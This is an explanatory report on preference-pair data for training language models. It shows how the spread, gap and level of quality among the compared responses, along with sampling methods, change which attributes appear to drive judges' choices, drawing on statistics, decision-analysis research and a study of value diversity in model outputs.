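# How the quality spread of compared responses shapes which preferences pairwise data reveals

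## What does a preference pair record, and how can its candidates differ?

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks which one a judge, either a person or a language model, preferred. Developers use these pairs to adjust a language model after it has learned to predict text, so that its answers become more helpful, accurate or safe. Some recent datasets contain 200,000 pairs or more. Researchers also treat the pairs as evidence of which attributes, or features on which responses can differ, people value in an answer. Examples include accuracy, length, a warm tone, tidy formatting and a particular moral outlook. A judge can choose only between the two responses offered, so the attributes that appear to drive the choices depend partly on which responses are paired.

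Developers rely on comparisons because judges find them easier than writing an answer or scoring one in isolation. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may be unable to decide between a score of 7.3 and 8.1 and still choose confidently between two responses.

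### From two responses to a training signal

A preference pair records a prompt, two responses and which one the judge preferred, but not why. In an example from Lambert, a prompt asks for the capital of France. One response is "Paris." and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. Suppose the judge prefers the longer one. The judge may have liked the date, the landmark or simply the length, and the label would be the same. The dataset usually omits the strength of the preference as well. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, with a strong preference for one response at each end, but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

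To get from marks to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a score and makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses, and *r* is the score. When the two scores are equal, judges pick each response with a probability of 50%. They pick the higher-scoring response with a probability of 73% when the scores differ by 1 and 98% when they differ by 4, so they choose the lower-scoring response less often as the gap grows.

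The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A preference between two excellent answers can therefore look exactly like a preference between two poor ones.

The older of the two common ways to train on the pairs starts with a reward model, which learns from them to give each response a score. The loss for each pair is −log σ(d), where σ is the logistic function and d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.02 when the chosen response is four points ahead, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, or correctly but by a small margin. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting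 too far from its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In place of a learned score it uses

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model now assigns to a response divided by the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β is a constant that developers set. For the pair about Paris, a DPO update makes the longer answer more probable relative to the shorter one, and the update gets smaller as the margin grows. Neither method receives the judge's reasons, so each reinforces whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected responses across the dataset, whether or not the judge cared about it.

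### Three distributions behind a dataset

A preference dataset combines a distribution of prompts, a distribution of responses given the prompt, and a distribution of labels given the responses. Developers can change any one of these without changing the others. For example, they can replace cooking questions with medical ones, hire different judges, or show the same judges different answers to the same questions. This report focuses on changes to the responses.

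Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, split this middle part into two steps. A model first generates a candidate pool, which is a set of responses to one prompt, and someone then chooses which pairs from the pool to compare. A pool of *d* responses contains *d*(*d* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a pool of four has 6 and a pool of twelve has 66. Developers commonly generate a few responses and label either one pair or every pair. Han and colleagues argue for generating a larger pool and choosing pairs from it more selectively, because human labels cost much more than generated text.

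The sampling policy is the rule that generates the pool of responses and picks the pairs. It determines how often each possible pair appears in the data, regardless of which response wins. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call these frequencies the comparison distribution in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

In practice, the responses in a pair are not always chosen independently of the labels. In many pipelines, a judge first scores the whole pool of responses, and the developers then use those scores to choose pairs. The judge's preferences therefore affect which responses are compared as well as which one wins.

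### Gap, spread and level

Three quantities describe the candidates' quality. The quality gap is the difference in overall quality between the two responses in a pair. The quality spread is how widely the responses in a pool differ in overall quality. The quality level is how good the compared responses are on average. The made-up pools below use Bradley–Terry scores, with the range of scores as a simple measure of spread.

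| Pool | Scores | Level (mean) | Spread (highest minus lowest) | Chance that the best beats the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5, 5, 5, 5.5 | 5 | 1 | 73% |
| B | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 4 | 98% |
| C | 7.5, 8, 8, 8.5 | 8 | 1 | 73% |

Pools A and B have the same level but very different spreads. Pools A and C have the same spread, and the judge's verdicts would split in the same proportions in both, even though every response in C is better than every response in A.

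A wide quality spread allows wide gaps between paired responses but doesn't guarantee them. Two responses drawn at random from pool B differ by 2.3 points on average, compared with 0.5 in pool A, but B also contains the pair 6 and 7, which differ by only one point. In real training data too, the quality gap within a pair can vary separately from the quality level of its responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that pairs whose preferred responses came from a small 3-billion-parameter model improved an 8-billion-parameter model about as much as an established dataset with far better preferred responses.

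Overall quality is a summary, so responses can be equal in quality and still differ in their attributes. Suppose a judge's score is points for accuracy plus points for warmth. Three responses with 3 and 1, 2 and 2, and 1 and 3 points all total 4, so their quality spread is zero even though they differ widely on both attributes. Three others with 1 and 2, 2 and 2, and 3 and 2 points total 3, 4 and 5. Their quality spread comes entirely from accuracy, because their warmth is the same. Only the first set could help someone learn how much judges value warmth.

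Even when two attributes vary, one verdict does not show how much of one the judge would trade for the other. Zhao describes a medical question with two answers, one cautious and one shorter but missing a critical caveat. The judge picks the cautious one, but finding out how much brevity the judge would give up for how much caution takes many pairs with different mixtures of the two.

Real pools often lack those mixtures because good attributes tend to occur together. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open language models, the developers had a judge model rate responses for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The four scores were so highly correlated that the team kept only helpfulness for a later stage of training. Better responses may really be better in all four respects, or the judge model's overall assessment of a response may affect each rating. Either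 way, a developer who selects pairs using such scores will seldom get one in which the more truthful response is less helpful.

### How developers obtain the candidates

The simplest way to get candidate responses is to give one model the same prompt several times. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word, must be high enough for the responses to differ. The Apertus team drew 12 responses per prompt from its smaller model and eight from its larger one, at a temperature of 1.0. Responses from the model being trained are called on-policy, and all others are off-policy.

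Adding a second model can introduce differences that resampling one model may not. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset with human labels, the developers used 17 models and always paired responses from different ones. At another stage of its work, the Apertus team used 24 models with between 0.5 billion and 675 billion parameters, specifically to get a wide range of quality. Mixing models also adds differences that have little to do with quality. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) counted the words or word fragments that must change to turn one response in a pair into the other. The average was 427 for pairs from a single Llama 2 model and 542 for pairs from two unrelated models, while the gap in reward score was smaller in the mixed pairs. The comparison of reward gaps is not quite even, because the Llama pairs were chosen for the widest gap among five samples, but the mixed pairs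 clearly differed more in wording relative to their gap in quality.

Some developers pair a strong model with a weak one and treat the strong model's response as preferred. For *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model family, the preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. No judge compares the individual responses, so the label depends only on which model is generally better. The pairs therefore reflect any stylistic differences between the models as well as the difference in ability.

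Best-of-N selection takes the response judged best from a pool of N as the preferred half of the pair. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note that the other half is usually either a random response from the rest of the pool or the worst one. With N = 2, both choices reduce to an ordinary comparison. In pool B above, pairing the best with the worst always gives 7 against 3 and discards the other five pairs, including the close one between 6 and 7. The policy is easy to combine with the others, and the Apertus team applied it both to its 24-model pool and to repeated samples from one model.

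Developers can also ask a model directly for varied responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) prompted a single model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. Because the model generates the responses together, a response of one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. A narrower method varies one chosen attribute. Lambert describes pairs in which the model answers once with an instruction to write only in lowercase and once without it, so a simple program can label the pair.

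### Four ways in which the pool alters the evidence

In the simplest case, the candidates rarely differ on something users disagree about. Zhang and colleagues imagine users who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some would welcome a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model rarely writes the religious reply, almost no pairs compare the two, so the labels cannot show that these users differ.

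A large difference in one attribute can also hide the effect of a smaller difference in another. If we add the answer "Lyon" to the responses about the capital of France, accuracy decides every pair that includes it, and the judge's preference for detail barely shows. In pairs of correct answers, detail decides the verdict. The judge's preferences are the same in both cases, but detail differs in decisiveness, which is the share of the variation in verdicts that an attribute accounts for in a given dataset.

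The fitted model also depends on the mix of pairs, because training averages over them. When no scores available to the model can match every preference in the data, Bradley–Terry training minimizes the average mismatch, as Pukdee and colleagues prove in their paper on pairwise comparison data. Pairs that appear more often count for more in that average. For example, judges might like extra length in short answers and dislike it in long ones, while the model can attach only one weight to length. That weight will be positive if most pairs contain short answers and negative if most contain long ones.

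The discussion so far has treated judges' preferences as fixed, but judges may also change their trade-offs depending on which answers they see. An attribute's weight is how much a judge's valuation changes per fixed unit of that attribute, such as one more factual error. The same error might weigh more heavily among nearly flawless answers than among answers full of mistakes. A change in weight caused by the range of values shown is a range effect. Lambert lists dependence on context and framing among the reasons human preferences do not meet the conditions for a single utility function, and hence a single reward score, to represent them.

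## Why can a different attribute decide when the judge's preferences stay the same?

An attribute can decide most verdicts in one dataset and few in another while the judge values it exactly as before. Imagine a judge who cares about only two attributes, accuracy and formatting, each measured on a fixed scale. One extra unit of accuracy adds 2 to the judge's valuation of a response, and one extra unit of formatting adds 0.5. These attribute weights never change, so the judge would always give up four units of formatting for one of accuracy. The verdict on a pair depends on the difference between the two valuations:

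$$\Delta V = 2\,\Delta a + 0.5\,\Delta f$$

Here Δa is the first response's lead in accuracy and Δf is its lead in formatting. Suppose the first response leads by 1 unit on accuracy and trails by 2 on formatting. Then ΔV = 2 − 1 = 1, and the more accurate response wins. If its accuracy lead is only 0.2 and the formatting gap is unchanged, ΔV = 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the better-formatted response wins.

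### One judge and two pools

Now let the judge label thousands of pairs from each of two candidate pools. In the wide pool, the accuracy differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 2. In the narrow pool, where all the responses are about equally accurate, it is 0.2. Formatting differences have a standard deviation of 1 in both pools, and for the moment they are independent of accuracy. The variances of the two contributions then simply add up:

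$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta V) = 2^2\sigma_a^2 + 0.5^2\sigma_f^2$$

This comes to 16 + 0.25 = 16.25 in the wide pool, where accuracy accounts for 98% of the total, and 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 in the narrow pool, where accuracy accounts for 39%. An attribute's contribution grows with the square of its spread, so making the accuracy differences ten times smaller makes their contribution a hundred times smaller. Accuracy still has four times the weight of formatting, but formatting is more decisive in the narrow pool.

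The same shift appears in win rates. Suppose that the differences follow a normal distribution and that the judge always picks the response with the higher valuation. Divide each difference by its own standard deviation and plot every pair as a point, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and formatting on the vertical one. The points are then equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. Pairs in which the first response is better formatted fill the upper half of the plot, an angle of π. A straight line through the center separates the pairs that the first response wins from those it loses, and it leans away from the vertical by an angle that depends on how much each attribute contributes. The winning part of the upper half therefore covers a right angle plus that lean, which gives

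$$P(\text{better-formatted response wins}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{0.5\,\sigma_f}{2\,\sigma_a}\right)$$

The fraction in brackets is 0.5/4 in the wide pool and 0.5/0.4 in the narrow one, so the better-formatted response wins 54% of wide-pool pairs and 79% of narrow-pool pairs. If there were no accuracy differences, the better-formatted response would always win. Someone who looked only at win rates would conclude that the judge gives formatting very little weight in the wide pool and a great deal in the narrow one.

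Real judges are less consistent, and this label noise pulls these figures toward 50%. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with these valuations as scores, the noise acts like a third, random attribute with a standard deviation of about 1.8. That is small compared with the typical valuation difference in the wide pool (4.0) but large compared with that in the narrow pool (0.64).

| | Wide pool | Narrow pool |
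|---|---|---|
| Accuracy's share of the variance in valuation | 98% | 39% |
| Better-formatted response wins, no noise | 54% | 79% |
| Better-formatted response wins, Bradley–Terry noise | 54% | 59% |
| More accurate response wins, no noise | 96% | 71% |
| More accurate response wins, Bradley–Terry noise | 87% | 57% |

In the narrow pool, noise has eight times the variance of the valuations, so most of the variation in verdicts comes from neither attribute. Formatting still matters slightly more than accuracy. If careless mistakes flipped 10% of labels at random, the noiseless figures of 79% and 54% would fall to 73% and 53%.

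An attribute can also be less decisive because responses differ on it less often, as in MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons analyzed in *BA-DPO* (2026). When one response was much longer than the other (a ratio of 1.5), the longer one won 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). When the two differed in formatting, the formatted one won at almost the same rate (log-odds of 0.98). But length differed in 58.7% of judgments and formatting in only 26.4%. If the log-odds are taken as weights, length contributes more than twice as much variance as formatting (0.99² × 0.587 against 0.98² × 0.264). The log-odds are only apparent weights, though, because they aren't adjusted for the other attribute or for the quality of the answers.

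### When better responses are also better formatted

Adjustment matters because good attributes tend to come together. Suppose the differences in accuracy and formatting have a correlation of 0.5, and an analyst has measured only formatting. A response that is one unit better formatted is then also more accurate on average, by 1 unit in the wide pool and 0.1 in the narrow one. The judge rewards that accuracy, and the analyst credits it to formatting. On the valuation scale, formatting's apparent weight is

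$$0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 \times \frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_f}$$

which is 2.5 in the wide pool and 0.7 in the narrow one. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Its size depends on the spread of the omitted attribute as well as on the correlation, so the same correlation does much more damage in the wide pool.

Formatting can therefore look important for two reasons. In the wide pool, four-fifths of its apparent weight comes from its correlation with accuracy. In the narrow pool, most of that weight reflects the judge's preference for formatting itself, and formatting also decides many verdicts. Win rates alone can't separate the two reasons. With this correlation and no label noise, the better-formatted response wins 70% of wide-pool pairs and 85% of narrow-pool pairs, even though the wide-pool figure comes mainly from accuracy.

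A negative correlation between accuracy and formatting can even reverse the sign of formatting's apparent weight when accuracy is left out. If the pool combines a strong model that writes plain prose with a weak one that often uses headings and bullet points, the correlation might be −0.5. Formatting's apparent weight would then be −1.5 in the wide pool and +0.3 in the narrow one, although the judge likes formatting equally in both. Leaving out formatting biases accuracy's weight too. With a correlation of +0.5, an analyst who measures only accuracy would put its weight at 2.1 in the wide pool and 3.25 in the narrow one, when the true weight is 2.

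Most analyses of preference pairs use logistic regression, which estimates weights in log-odds. Omitting an attribute then also shrinks the estimated weights of the remaining attributes, because the verdicts look less predictable. Even if accuracy and formatting were uncorrelated, leaving out accuracy would cut formatting's estimated weight from 0.5 to about 0.2 in the wide pool and hardly change it in the narrow one. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate would be about 1.1 instead of 2.5 in the wide pool, and would stay at about 0.7 in the narrow one.

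In votes on real answers, the measured link between a feature and winning can depend heavily on which other features are controlled for. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They measured the difference between the two answers on each formatting feature in standard deviations. A response one standard deviation ahead in bold text had 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only formatting feature in the analysis, and 19% higher odds once headers, lists, emoji and code blocks were included. The figure for headers fell from 22% to 9%, and for lists from 17% to 7%. On the somewhat smaller set of votes with every measurement available, the figure for bold fell from 20% to 11% when length and linguistic features were added.

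All those estimates adjust for which model wrote each answer. Without that adjustment, the last figure for bold would have been 29% instead of 11%. A model's identity is a rough substitute for its average quality, so the drop is what we would expect if better models also use more bold. The adjustment doesn't show how much of the remaining 11% is a taste for bold, because an individual answer can be both clearer and more correct than its model's average. Zilinskas and colleagues accept both explanations and say that separating them would take an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed.

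Controlling for an attribute that carries information about quality also removes some of that information. If formatting and accuracy have a correlation of 0.5, removing everything that formatting predicts also removes a quarter of the variance in accuracy. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own style corrections and therefore describes the corrected values as conservative. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that preference data typically contain several correlated surface features, each of which carries some information about quality. In one study it cites, balancing the data by length made reward scores depend less on length but also made them worse at predicting people's preferences.

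The French rankings give weaker evidence of the same kind. Zilinskas and colleagues compared them with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability, for the 38 models that appeared in both. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is well within the margin of error, so adjusting for formatting may not have removed any quality, but there is also no sign that it brought the ranking closer to ability.

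When two attributes almost always favor the same response, statistical controls can't separate their effects. In the original comparisons for *JudgmentBench* (2026), a test of ways to evaluate quality, the longer output was also the one designed to be better 99.3% of the time. People preferred the output designed to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, but it was impossible to tell from those votes whether they were responding to quality or length. The researchers then produced new versions with the lengths reversed and asked the same people to judge again. This still didn't fully separate quality from length, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to a target length can change its quality.

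### Units that carry over between datasets

Analysts often report standardized coefficients, which measure the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference instead of a one-unit difference. This lets them put word counts and emoji counts on the same chart. But a standardized coefficient is the weight multiplied by the standard deviation, so it also depends on the spread of the pool. For the judge in the example, with both attributes measured and independent, accuracy's coefficient is 2 × 2 = 4 in the wide pool and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in the narrow one, while formatting's is 0.5 in both. Accuracy appears to matter eight times as much as formatting in the wide pool and slightly less than formatting in the narrow one.

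Statisticians have objected to such comparisons for decades. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) raised the objection with epidemiologists in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, and *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* advises against using standardized coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations. Even within one dataset, the result depends on the method of standardizing. When Zilinskas and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of differences at each end before standardizing, the overall figure for bold was 22% instead of 19%. They also warn that their coefficients can't be compared numerically with those from an earlier analysis of another website, which standardized the relative difference between two answers instead of the raw difference.

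Win-rate changes are easier to understand but no easier to compare. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues used a neural network to find the features on which paired responses differ in seven datasets. For each feature, they estimated how much the predicted win rate changes between pairs where the first response has more of the feature and pairs where it has less, holding the length difference constant. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on model answers, Markdown formatting such as headings and lists raised the win rate by 19 points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. In Community Alignment, a dataset Zhang and colleagues built by prompting for diverse values, an emphasis on sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points.

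Those last two numbers may not reflect equally strong dislikes, because they also depend on what else differed within the pairs. In the example with Bradley–Terry noise, the better-formatted response wins 54% of wide-pool pairs and the worse-formatted one 46%, a change of about 7 points. In the narrow pool, the same weight and the same formatting differences produce a change of about 19 points. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment's responses have a relatively consistent style, which may let content decide more of the choices. Their analysis also examines each feature separately and controls only for length, so a feature's measured effect may partly come from other features that accompany it. They report that the features correlate with the choices and make no causal claim.

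Measuring attributes in fixed units keeps the estimated weights from depending on spread. If the analyst measures accuracy in factual errors and formatting in headings, for example, and includes both in the analysis, the judge's weights come out as 2 and 0.5 in either pool, apart from sampling error. The analyst should still report the standard deviation of each difference, because multiplying it by the weight shows how decisive the attribute was in that dataset.

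Omitted attributes distort weights in fixed units just as badly, as the apparent weights of 2.5 and 0.7 show. Bradley–Terry coefficients also depend on how consistent the judges are. If the noise doubled, the estimates would fall from 2 and 0.5 to 1 and 0.25. Their ratio would still be four, so exchange rates between attributes carry over better than the weights do. Louviere and colleagues (2008) describe both problems in research on consumer choice. Giving different people different sets of options can produce "apparent" differences in their sensitivity to price, and can also change how variable their choices are, which rescales every coefficient. Attributes such as warmth also have no obvious fixed unit, and a rating scale works only if raters use it the same way for both datasets.

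### Stated importance and the range of options

An alternative is to ask people directly how much each attribute matters. Decision analysts, who help people choose among options with several attributes, have long asked such questions and studied how the answers should depend on the range of options. Their usual model multiplies each attribute's score by a weight and adds up the results. They often score an attribute's worst available level as 0 and its best as 100, so the actual difference between 0 and 100 depends on which options are available. When that difference grows, the attribute's weight must grow in proportion to keep the person's preferences the same. This is called the range-sensitivity principle.

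Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the exact adjustment. If all the weights add up to 1, and the range of one attribute changes by a factor *T* in terms of value, its weight *w* should become

$$w' = \frac{T\,w}{T\,w + 1 - w}$$

If the ranges are proportional to the standard deviations, the judge of accuracy and formatting gives accuracy a normalized weight of 0.89 in the wide pool. Moving to the narrow pool makes *T* = 0.1, and the weight should fall to 0.44. Keeping it at 0.89 would imply that one unit of accuracy is worth 40 units of formatting, when the judge values it at four. The principle therefore requires the normalized weight to change if the judge's preferences stay the same. Experiments on the trade-offs themselves are needed to test whether a wider range also changes the rate at which people trade attributes.

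Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people adjust an attribute's weight when its range changes. Students weighted six attributes of five apartments and of five sites for a natural gas plant, then did so again after the researchers changed the range of one attribute. The instructions told them to take the ranges into account. Of the 40 new weights from the 20 students who could follow the procedure, 19 moved in the right direction and one was correct. The required changes were often small, so the researchers tried a simpler problem in a second experiment. They described three cars by gas mileage and how heavy they were, gave mileage a weight of two-thirds, then doubled every car's mileage. The weight on mileage should have risen to 0.8. Of 34 students asked whether it should change, 24 said no and five gave the exact answer. Another 35 were told to change the weights, and most of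 those whose answers could be analyzed moved them in the wrong direction, although the researchers suspected that the wording had confused them.

Later studies found that people adjust their weights to attribute ranges, but too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and obtained weights both by asking directly for the ratio of importance between attributes and by a regression procedure. The weights from both methods changed less than the theory requires, but those from regression came closer. According to a review by Monat (2009), *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment.

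Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people how much attributes matter in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance hardly changed with the range, scoring 0.12 on the same index in Monat's review. Swing weights, for which people compare the value of moving different attributes from their worst available level to their best, scored 0.62. Trade-off questions, which ask how much of one attribute people would exchange for another, scored highest, at 0.63 to 0.78. Fischer's explanation is that weights respond more to the range when the task makes people compare amounts of different attributes. Judges have to do this when each response in a preference pair is better on a different attribute, but not when a survey asks them whether accuracy is important.

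The insensitivity of direct ratings need not be a mistake. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people asked about importance already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to revise it for the particular options offered. Monat concludes that analysts should change the scale instead of the weights. In a worked example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The options include a Cavalier for $15,900 and an Accord for $16,100 that is better in every other respect. If the analyst stretches the available prices over the whole scale from 0 to 10, the Cavalier gets 7 points for price alone and the Accord gets 3 in total, so a $200 difference decides the choice. On a scale that runs from $12,000 to $20,000, the prices score 5.1 and 4.9, and the Accord wins. This scale is a fixed unit, and it solves the problem as long as its endpoints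 match the range the buyer had in mind.

Market researchers see the same dependence on range in conjoint analysis, a method that infers the importance of product features from people's ratings of, or choices among, hypothetical products. Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein (1990), in *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels*, already described the influence of the range as well known. Verlegh, Schifferstein and Wittink (2002), in *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance*, tested five measures of importance, including graded comparisons between two products and people's own ratings of importance, and found that all five changed with the range. The result for people's own ratings is hard to reconcile with Fischer's finding, and it suggests that insensitivity to range depends on how the question is asked. Inserting two intermediate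 levels between the extremes also changed the conjoint estimates, about as much as tripling the range did.

For language models, there is a wide gap between the attributes people call important and those that predict their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated the importance of attributes such as factuality and creativity and then scored responses from 21 models. People who called an attribute more important gave hardly more weight to the text feature meant to measure it, with an average increase of 0.09 points on a 100-point rating scale and a margin of error that included zero. Ratings rose 5.6 points with each standard deviation increase in length, which the survey never mentioned. Participants stated their priorities before seeing any responses, so they could not consider how widely the responses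 varied on each attribute, but the study did not test whether this caused the gap. Poor measurement explains at least part of it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of how good each model was on an attribute, people's stated priorities did predict their ratings.

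## Which preferences can a given set of responses not show at all?

If both responses in every pair agree on an attribute, no label can reveal a preference about it. When judges weigh several attributes, the Bradley–Terry chance that the first response wins is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k\Big)$$

where *w*ₖ is the weight of attribute *k* and Δₖ is the first response's lead on it. If Δₖ is zero in every pair, *w*ₖ drops out of the formula, and a weight of 5 fits the labels exactly as well as a weight of −5. More judges or more pairs of the same kind don't help. A reward model trained on these pairs will still score responses that differ on the attribute, but any difference in score comes from the model's starting parameters and from other attributes, since no judge ever chose between such responses.

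An attribute has to vary within pairs for the data to show a preference about it. In the earlier example, suppose half of the users struggling with a loss choose between two religious replies, and the other half between two secular ones. The dataset then contains many replies of both kinds but no evidence about which kind people prefer. An attribute that differs in 5% of pairs is a milder problem, because 10,000 pairs then include 500 that provide evidence about it, and collecting more labels improves the estimate.

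### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues measured how far ordinary model responses fall short of the variety people want. The polling company YouGov recruited about 15,000 adults in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a set of 60 everyday requests, such as one for a catchy travel blog headline, and chose among four responses to each.

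Most of the response sets varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as tolerance and a say in public decisions). The same two dimensions stood out in an earlier exploratory study, in which about 1,000 people wrote their ideal replies to some prompts. For each prompt in the main survey, the researchers picked three responses written by the model Llama 3.3 70B, one for each end of a dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth option was Llama's ordinary answer.

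The researchers scored a choice as 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, and 0.5 if it was balanced, then averaged each person's scores. In every country, the averages centered near the balanced point, and sizable groups leaned toward each of the four corners. The 21 models were much more alike. A judge model compared their free answers to the same prompts with the balanced response, and in English almost all the models were in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

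That 41% is a rough figure. The researchers excluded every choice of Llama's ordinary answer from the main analysis because that answer usually sat at the secular-rational or self-expressive end, which gave that end two options. Participants picked the ordinary answer between 35% of the time (India) and 61% of the time (United States). When the researchers included these choices, people's scores shifted toward self-expression, although a substantial group in each country stayed on the survival side. After the exclusion, a typical American had five or six usable choices across both dimensions. Someone who made three choices at random among the curated responses would score below 0.25 or above 0.75 about 30% of the time, so part of the spread between individuals is due to chance.

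The result also depends on language. In French, Italian and Portuguese, models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival-oriented answers. The tested models date from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Why a higher temperature did not help

Preference datasets usually offer judges at most four candidates, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often a set of four contained at least one response of a given kind. Averaged across models, 15% of sets contained a response expressing traditional values and 30% contained one expressing survival values, with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. In a set with a traditional response, at most four of the six pairs can compare traditional with non-traditional responses. So at most 10% of all pairs can show anything about a preference for traditional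 answers.

Sampling at a higher temperature varies the wording of responses, but not necessarily the values they express. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's replies at a temperature of 1 began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Across temperatures from 0 to 1, the researchers found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values covered.

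Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to fix this. If each response has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four includes at least one traditional response 15% of the time, and raising that to 60% would take 23 independent draws. It would take even more if some prompts almost never elicit a traditional answer. Adding other models helps little if they have the same tendency, which the researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

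Their alternative is to have one model write four varied responses together, as described above. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The prompt asks for diverse values without naming any. Average coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. In the procrastination example, one reply treated the delay as a sign that the user needed a break, and another suggested working for just five minutes.

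Negative correlation alone cannot explain gains this large. If the models had written traditional responses as often as before but never put two in the same set, coverage could have risen from 15% to 22% at most. For survival values, the limit is 44%. The instruction must also have made the rarer kinds of response more common. This fits the researchers' view that the models have learned about other values but do not express them by default.

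### What four training methods learned

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the missing variation matters for training by using three sets of candidate responses to PRISM's opening prompts, many of which concern values or controversies. One set came from Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 1, one was PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one came from Llama instructed to represent diverse values. A GPT-4o judge always picked the response closest to one chosen value, such as traditional values. The researchers then trained two Llama models on each dataset, and the same judge compared them with their untrained versions. A win rate of 50% means that training did not shift the model toward the value.

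They tried four methods. Prompt steering shows the model ten preferred responses as examples, without changing its parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferred responses. DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) both start from the fine-tuned model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a response for scoring better than the model's other responses to the same prompt. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model and traditional values.

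| Method | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% |

Results for the other values were similar. With DPO and the same small model, the win rate for survival values rose from 51% with ordinary sampling from one model to 81% with the diverse candidates, and the win rate for self-expression values rose from 68% to 96%. The win rate for secular-rational values rose least, from 53% to 70%. Across both model sizes, all four values and the three methods that change the model's parameters, win rates ranged from 43% to 68% with ordinary sampling and from 55% to 96% with the diverse candidates.

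Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods fail to learn these preferences from ordinary samples. This is slightly too strong, since GRPO reached 65% for survival values with PRISM's original responses. Diverse candidates also did not always help. Steering the small model toward survival values gave a win rate of 43% with examples from the diverse set and 49% with examples from the 21 models.

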